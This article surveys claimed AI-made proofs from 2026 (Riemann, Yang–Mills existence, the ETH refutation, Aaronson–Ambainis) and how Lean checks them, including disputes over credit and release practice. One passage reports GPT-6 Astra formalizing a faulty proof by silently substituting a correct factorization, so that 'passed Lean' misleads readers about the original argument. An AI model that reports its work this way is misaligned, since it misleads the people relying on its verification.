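OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. One is a claimed proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991, and it concerns waves that obey the standard wave equation, such as idealized ripples or sound. Many small ripples can arrive at the same place at the same moment and form a sharp peak. They then move apart, so the peak should be much smaller when the wave is averaged over a stretch of time. The conjecture states exactly how much smaller.

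The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about needles. In 1917, Soichi Kakeya asked how small an area is enough to turn a needle around, and mathematicians later showed that the area can be as small as one likes. The modern conjecture concerns sets that contain a unit-length needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but it must still have the full dimension of the space around it if the conjecture is true.

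Local smoothing is connected to the Kakeya conjecture because a wave can travel along a thin tube, which is much like a thick needle. If tubes pointing in many directions could fit into an extremely small set, waves traveling along them could stay concentrated there for too long, which local smoothing rules out. Mathematicians had already proved the Kakeya conjecture in up to three dimensions, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* notes, so only the extension to all higher dimensions is new. Local smoothing would also imply Stein's restriction conjecture, a related question about waves built from a limited range of frequencies.

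OpenAI released this manuscript directly and left specialists to organize their own review. For the other two results of October 26, it recruited outside experts to examine and explain them.

### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But they calculate with approximations, often by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points and then making the grid finer and finer. To prove that the theory exists mathematically, someone must show that this process, or another one, leads to a well-defined theory that obeys a fixed list of axioms. When Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten described the prize problem, they knew of no non-trivial theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) that met any reasonable set of axioms. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics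 Slop* quotes their description at length.

OpenAI's result covers only the existence part of the Millennium problem. The other part, the mass gap, requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. The company also claims existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, including quarks, and for what it calls a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics.

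The model wrote its Yang–Mills proof on September 9, four days after its Navier–Stokes proof, and its quantum chromodynamics proof on September 18. OpenAI then waited for the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof, which was finished on October 16. It gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing it.

On November 10, the committee said it was satisfied that the existence proof was correct. Its members had checked that the Lean statement matched the official problem, and they published the formalization, which is about a million lines long. But they withheld the written proof and said they did not claim to understand it fully, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

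Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have been working on the same problem and posting their material publicly. They have a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional theory. They also say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, but it is tens of thousands of pages long and unchecked.

### The limits of computation

OpenAI's third claim of October 26 was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas such as

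$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3\lor x_4)$$

where each variable is either true or false, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The task, known as 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices, which for 100 variables is about $1.27\times10^{30}$. Clever methods avoid trying them all. The hypothesis states that even the best method needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

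OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than this for every such $\delta$. One example of such a running time would be $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, whose exponent for 10,000 variables is 100 instead of 10,000. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm also goes beyond the problem in the hypothesis by counting exactly how many choices make the formula true, with a modest amount of memory, and by handling clauses of any fixed length. It does not settle whether P equals NP, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

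An unreleased OpenAI model found a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 16, and a Lean version of the proof was ready a day later, Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still refutes the hypothesis, according to *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* on the Czech technology site Root.cz.

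Anthropic announced on the same day that one of its own models had refuted the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published written arguments and Lean proofs. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi said his first reaction was surprise, while Williams, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis is true. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look.

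A much more readable refutation had appeared by late November. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore constructions and formalize their sketches, but they credit the main ideas to themselves. Because of their proof, confidence that the hypothesis is false no longer depends only on long machine-written arguments and the accompanying Lean statements.

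Anthropic made another claim about computation on November 24. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, both are longer sums of products, with more than six billion terms each for a 13-by-13 table. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed by any sequence of additions and multiplications whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

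An internal Claude model wrote a 70-page proof of Valiant's conjecture, and the proof has also passed Lean. It is less well established than the refutations and proofs that outside experts have examined. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

### Quantum computers and random data

On November 6, the physics startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed the conjecture in 2008 to explain when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, with speed measured by how many times a computer has to look at its input. Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, the best-known example of such an advantage, exploits a hidden pattern in the problem. The conjecture implies that quantum computers never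 have an exponential advantage on random data, which almost never contain a useful pattern.

The mathematical statement is about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input $T$ times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the input bits. Call this polynomial $f$ and its degree $d$. The influence of a bit measures how much $f$ changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture states that

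$$\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

for some fixed $C$, where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ measures how much $f$ varies over random inputs. In other words, if a polynomial of low degree varies noticeably, at least one bit must matter noticeably. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one on most inputs. It looks up the most influential bit, works out what remains of the polynomial and repeats this until the remaining bits hardly matter.

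David Turturean of Physical Superintelligence built the research system, gave it the problem and reviewed the paper. The system ran copies of an Anthropic model and produced a complete proof on the third day. The company then had it work on related problems, and it improved the result twice. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the company had early access to.

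The crucial step is a new inequality about sets of binary inputs. The system derived it by using determinants to pair inputs. The argument builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

Two independent implementations of Lean have checked the final theorems. One of the theorems relies on a published result that nobody has formalized for the project, as Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, called the proof a huge result, although their comments come from the company's own announcement. Aaronson has since written that he considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it. He is one of the two people who posed the question,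 so he is especially well placed to judge whether the result answers it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. One way to state it gives every power of a prime $p$ the weight $\log p$ and every other whole number the weight zero. Mathematicians write this weight as $\Lambda(n)$ and call it the von Mangoldt function. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7 contribute a total of $\log 2520$, or about 7.8. The total up to $X$ tends to stay close to $X$, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap never grows much faster than the square root of $X$:

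$$\left|\sum_{n\le X}\Lambda(n)-X\right|\le C\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2$$

for some constant $C$ and every $X\ge 2$. The generalized hypothesis makes similar claims about primes in regular patterns, such as those that end in 7.

Claude had already produced a smaller result in this area. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but while trying had found a new partial result about the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who examined the result.

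On November 20, Alpöge posted a four-page letter saying that he and Claude had proved both the original hypothesis and the generalized one. The blog thezvi quotes much of the letter. Its timeline begins on October 6 with a result in OpenAI's large release, on determinants in the style of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on November 16 with the generalized hypothesis, so the work took about six weeks. The announcement did not identify the version of Claude.

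The proof descends from one that Stepanov published in 1969. He worked in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have. His idea was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over, as $(x-2)^3$ is at $x=2$. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repetitions. If each of $N$ solutions is a zero at least $m$ times over, then

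$$N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

A large $m$ therefore gives a tight limit on $N$. To show that a polynomial has repeated zeros, one differentiates it and checks that the derivatives are zero at the same points. The analogy with whole numbers fails here, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

According to the letter, a chain of "theta lifts" replaces repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain stands in for one repetition. Alpöge had noticed two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where they might combine. Claude then proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for the sum up to $X$, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singles out this proposal as one of dozens of contributions that astonished him, and writes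 that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

The reliability of this outline depends on Alpöge's understanding of the proof. He says in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released only Lean code because the machine-generated draft in ordinary language exceeds 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the code contains about 175,000 files.

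The evidence that the proof is correct is strong. A day after the announcement, two independent groups expressed "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the result was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

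### New methods or known ones?

Experts have so far described the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs mainly as completing other people's research programs. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, was thrilled by the solution but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten sees great complexity in Balaban's program but no obvious barrier to finishing it, and believes that "ten Balabans" could have done so by the 1990s. He calls the result a very important milestone, but he knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is still far off.

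Both results are examples of what Boden calls exploration, and both take it further than people had. This may be due to labor as much as insight, since a system that can run thousands of copies of itself is well suited to a research program that requires years of intricate calculation. Neither result shows that the system could have devised the research program.

More of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is new, including its central inequality, but it too extends earlier combinatorial work. Much of the difficulty with the Exponential Time Hypothesis may have been that so many researchers believed it. Mazor and Pass found an elementary argument only a month after the announcements, but they knew which answer to look for and had a model to help them, so this doesn't prove that the original discovery was easy.

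The Riemann proof has the best claim to a new method. It uses theta lifts in place of repeated zeros, which, if correct, would extend Stepanov's argument to a setting where it had seemed unable to work. Alpöge calls one of the ideas behind the proof "new and shocking", but he is a co-discoverer and works for the company that made Claude. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compares a correct proof to a "Rosetta Stone" connecting branches of mathematics, provided people also understand it. Nobody has yet read the whole argument, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively soon.

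## How are machine-made proofs checked, and what do the checks miss?

Specialists trust the Riemann proof because it passed Lean, although nobody has read it in full. Lean's check is very reliable, but it covers less than people often assume.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as programmers distinguish types of data such as numbers and text, and it treats a proof as an object of that type. A complete theorem can be as short as this:

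```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem seven_is_odd : IsOdd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number $n$ as odd if some whole number $k$ satisfies $n=2k+1$. In the second line, `IsOdd 7` is the statement and `⟨3, rfl⟩` is its proof, called a proof term. The 3 is the value of $k$, and `rfl` (short for "reflexivity") means that both sides of the equation work out to the same number. A small program called the kernel calculates $2\times 3+1=7$ and accepts the proof. If the proof term had contained 4 instead of 3, the kernel would have got 9 and rejected it.

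For a long theorem, a person or a model gives instructions such as "simplify this" or "use induction" instead of writing the proof term by hand, and parts of Lean outside the kernel turn those instructions into the term. The kernel then checks every step of the term, so even if the model hallucinates or the other parts have bugs, only a fault in the kernel could let a false theorem through. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

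Most proofs also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. A new proof can use these theorems without proving them again.

A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem if it contains `sorry`, which marks a gap in the proof, or an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so checkers search for both. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, reports finding neither in the main files of a release of ten results.

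A mistake in the statement is harder to catch. Suppose the definition above mistakenly read `n = k + 1`. The kernel would then accept a proof that 8 is odd, because $8=7+1$. The proof would be valid under that definition, and only a person who knows what "odd" should mean would notice the problem. In the thread *MENTA v6* (May 2025), a newcomer to Lean's discussion forum announced a formalization connected to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, a reader quoted a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder, so even a valid proof about it would establish nothing about the real function.

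### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In a joint statement the day after Alpöge released his code, the Lean and Mathlib communities explained why they were confident in it. Two organizations endorsed the statement: the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the text. It applies four criteria that a blog about Lean, the Xena Project, had published eight days before the proof came out:

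- The formal statement must be correct. The communities used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that produced it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.
- The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
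- The code must prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- The proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

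The proof checkers ran on an export containing only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the tests. All 175,187 modules passed, and the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on November 22 the official kernel was still rechecking the complete export, but the checks that had finished had found no errors. The generalized hypothesis that Alpöge proved covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not the much broader families to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

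Jennifer Nielsen disputed the verdict on the day of the announcement, when she claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw. On November 23 she posted a preprint and wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, helped spread her claims, as Singal (2026) recounts. But the third criterion directly addresses this objection, because the comparison tools had already confirmed that the theorem in the code is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. A successful objection would have to show that Mathlib's definitions are wrong, or that several separately written checkers share the same fault. Neither seems likely, and Singal found that experts thought the result had held up.

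### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI described its Lean code for Navier–Stokes as a formalization of the results in its written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that the arguments differ in places.

A model that formalizes a proof usually starts with the theorem in Lean and a written proof to guide it, then revises its code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the written proof. In one demonstration, GPT-6 Astra was asked to formalize a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization. Someone told only that "the proof passed Lean" would wrongly conclude that the original proof was correct.

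One of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a lemma about undoing a derivative. Given a function $F$ that repeats in two directions, the lemma finds another function, $N^{-1}F$, whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is $F$. It then limits how large that function and its derivatives can be:

$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

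Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size reached by $F or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The Lean bound is weaker because it depends on one more derivative of $F$. Both arguments break $F$ into waves and add up their contributions. In both, undoing the derivative uses one order of smoothness. The paper then uses three more orders to make the sum finite, while the Lean code uses four.

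The second mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, and it cites a known theorem in doing so. The Lean proof doesn't need that theorem and reaches a different bound, which also depends on how sharply the velocity difference varies in space.

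Neither mismatch shows that the written proof is wrong, and the team doesn't claim otherwise. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds. But the paper needs the same review as any other, because mathematicians will learn the method from it and may reuse its lemmas, including the stronger bound that the corresponding Lean code doesn't establish.

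Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. They show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in all cases. This result applies to methods that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't rule out useful checks on a particular paper. When the team asked Astra, which had written the Lean version, about the passage, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes. The prompts told it where to look, which made the task easier, but OpenAI could have asked the same question about every lemma before publishing.

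### The errors of October

Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results in the October 6 release have a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine gives a figure of about a third, which may count something other than main results. By either count, most of the release depended on arguments that neither Lean nor outside specialists had checked.

Errors emerged within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. These revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and one updated citation, according to *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a roundup of Retraction Watch reports. Lean would have limited the damage from the sign error, because a theorem that uses a failed step doesn't compile.

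The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions only clarified the text and nobody could have read most of the release in one day. Alex Townsend of Cornell expects more errors to turn up. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

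### Automatic formalization

Until recently, few mathematicians would have considered formalizing hundreds of new results, because the work was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). A formal proof must include every step, even those that a written proof skips because any specialist can fill them in. When Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, wanted the Lean community to check one complicated new proof, the effort was unusual enough for *Nature* to report on it in 2021 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

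Language models can now do much of this work, which is called autoformalization. Early results were poor. In May 2026, Meta released what it described as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that they were full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts judged the work sound. On November 9, Anthropic researchers said the job now took 30 hours.

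Anyone can confirm that the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, because the theorem is just that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. A textbook is harder to check because every definition and theorem has to keep its meaning, and a wrong definition can make all the theorems that use it true but irrelevant. This makes the more recent work of the startup Axiom Math impressive in a different way. In November, it announced formalizations of a huge open textbook on algebraic geometry and of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, was among the independent experts who praised Axiom's work.

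These projects also check human mathematics. While formalizing the classification, Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal version had passed checking by November 10.

If formalization keeps getting cheaper, developers will have little excuse for releasing hundreds of unchecked proofs. Someone will still need to read the definitions and decide which results belong in a shared library. The 32 mathematicians at an October meeting at Harvard recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

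### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Formalization settles whether a result is true, but mathematicians usually want more from a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of mathematicians released in June 2026, says that proofs provide both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why something is true. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that 25 leading mathematicians wrote an open letter in September calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight.

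Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had recently tried to learn from such a proof. It concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how quickly two players' chance of winning falls as they must win more copies of a game at once. The players can't communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. In 2016, Yuen showed that the chance falls at least polynomially. He hoped to prove that it falls exponentially, and in August 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it does.

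Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he presumes the AI proof about quantum parallel repetition is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but that he doesn't understand it yet. Its paper goes through a long stretch of routine preparation, then introduces the crucial step in Section 4 without indicating that this is the new idea. First Proof's referees made much the same complaint about other AI proofs. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would try this approach or what else it could prove. An hour of asking ChatGPT didn't help much.

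The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since said the 250,000 pages he mentioned in his announcement were a joke. He did not want to attach a "slop writeup" to such a famous problem, so he released only the code, which he describes as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explaining the methods, according to unwire.hk, so work has started on turning the code into mathematics that people can learn.

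Lean also doesn't check whether an author has credited earlier work. Mathematicians complained about missing attribution after OpenAI's August release. The company told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

### What should developers publish?

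The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has proposed rules for such releases. OpenAI had approached some of its nine members about joining an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

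AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. Since companies may continue anyway, it sets out what they should do when they have a result. If a mathematician fully understands the proof, that person should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should:

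- search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a helpful introduction and precise statements;
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost;
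- formalize the proof as far as possible, in a form that lets others confirm which statement it proves;
- for large releases, explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The group also wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofits deciding how to distribute the money.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, had made a similar case for disclosure the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) compares AI proofs to experiments, where researchers must describe their methods as well as their results. Several readers objected that nobody demands this of human mathematicians, who can publish a valid proof without explaining how they thought of it. Woit replied that disclosure is meant to help mathematicians understand what the new tools do, not to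 let them repeat the discovery. His reply is persuasive when the question is what a model can do, since a proof alone doesn't show that, but readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true don't need the prompts.

OpenAI's October release came a week after AGMAI's recommendations and only partly met them. The Lean proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning followed the advice, but OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub as "raw research data", and their quality varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, however, thought the papers he had seen were better at citing other people's work. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The company has promised to fund workshops and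 conferences on the results, and mathematicians expect that understanding them all could take months or years.

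## Who chose the problems and supplied the ideas?

Checking a proof doesn't reveal whose ideas went into it. Research involves choosing a question, finding an approach, carrying it out, checking the result and explaining it to others. In the main mathematical results of 2026, people chose nearly all the questions, and models did most of the work of carrying out the approaches. Accounts differ most over who found the approaches.

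The work behind a February 2026 result in particle physics was divided fairly cleanly between physicists, who chose the problem, and a model, which found a general formula they had missed. The physicists, working with OpenAI, studied gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. They wanted to calculate the amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is, for a class of collisions whose amplitudes others had long assumed to be zero in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes who did what. The physicists identified a special case in which the amplitudes were not zero, an observation that goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. They calculated these amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the formulas quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured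 a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 then independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

A prompt can make it hard to tell whether a person or the model supplied an idea. For Problem 6 of First Proof, OpenAI's staff told their model to "try using a BSS barrier type argument". BSS stands for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, who invented a way to build a set piece by piece while a "barrier" keeps certain quantities from growing too large. The staff therefore supplied much of the approach, though the model still had to work out how to set up the argument, which they warned would take hard thinking. Cursor's system reportedly solved the same problem without human help, so the hint may not have been essential, but OpenAI's proof can't show that.

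The table divides up the main results in the same way.

| Result | Question | Approach | Carrying out | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Erdős; OpenAI tried a collection of his problems | Model | Model | Outside mathematicians | Outside mathematicians, in a companion paper |
| Euler with an outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, extended by the pair with several models | Mostly models | Lean | Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had not finished when they published |
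| Navier–Stokes | Clay Institute; OpenAI staff selected it | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, extended by agents | Agents, managed by staff | Lean, through GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's 166-page paper |
| October release | Reportedly OpenAI; perhaps the model in some cases | Model | Model | Lean for fewer than half | The model's manuscripts |
| Yang–Mills existence | Clay Institute; OpenAI selected it | Balaban's program, extended by the model | Model | Lean; physicists compared the statements | Nobody yet |
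| Aaronson–Ambainis | Aaronson and Ambainis; Turturean selected it | AI system, building on earlier combinatorics | AI system | Lean; Turturean reviewed the paper | The company's paper |
| Riemann | Riemann; Alpöge selected it | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean and Mathlib communities | Nobody yet |

The unit distance proof is the clearest case of a model finding the approach to a famous problem, since specialists were surprised that the proof's tools applied to it. In Mazor and Pass's short refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, humans supplied the main ideas.

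### Three human inputs to the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI gave some groups of agents statements A and B, which say that fluid motion stays smooth, and gave others C and D, which say that it can break down. The agents could have read all four in the official problem, but assigning them ensured that some agents worked on each. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the equations without the outside force, assuming that it makes no difference to whether a breakdown occurs. Agents that followed most of the literature might therefore have neglected C and D. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of agents assigned to each statement, which matters because a large majority on C and D would have strongly hinted at where the answer lay, whereas an even split would have given no hint.

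After the Euler result came in, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. This took research judgement, like a supervisor telling a student which of several projects to drop. It didn't take much mathematical insight, because every specialist knows that the two sets of equations are closely related. The agents had also produced the Euler solution that staff put into the prompts.

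The exchange of insights between groups is harder to assess, because the group that finished the proof was one of those that received other groups' findings. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes this as researchers passing key ideas between teams. OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, added that his colleagues had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics.

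If this account is complete, none of the three inputs contained the construction that makes the proof work. The agents produced it by extending a method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. People decided which problem should get the computing power and when the groups should share what they had. Bubeck's early description of the proof as made "with very little human input" is fair if it refers to the mathematics, but it leaves out several decisions about how to run the search. It also doesn't rule out an outside hint, since someone could pass on the word "forced" without understanding fluid dynamics.

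### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about, among other things, whether the company had such a hint. On August 31, Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis" on X. OpenAI's staff took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, according to Hindustan Times, and launched their own attempt the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has confirmed that rumors about Anthropic prompted the attempt. The rumors were wrong about the details, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

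Buckmaster made his complaint public when the pair released their results. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their method and then concentrated on the outside force. He found this suspicious because few other people were working on that approach. He was also worried because he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. As Willison quotes him, he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and was told only that it "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and got no answer. He stressed that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

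OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck as saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Noam Brown said that nobody at the company had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. But OpenAI also conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. De-identification removes details that point to a particular user, but not necessarily the mathematical ideas in the data.

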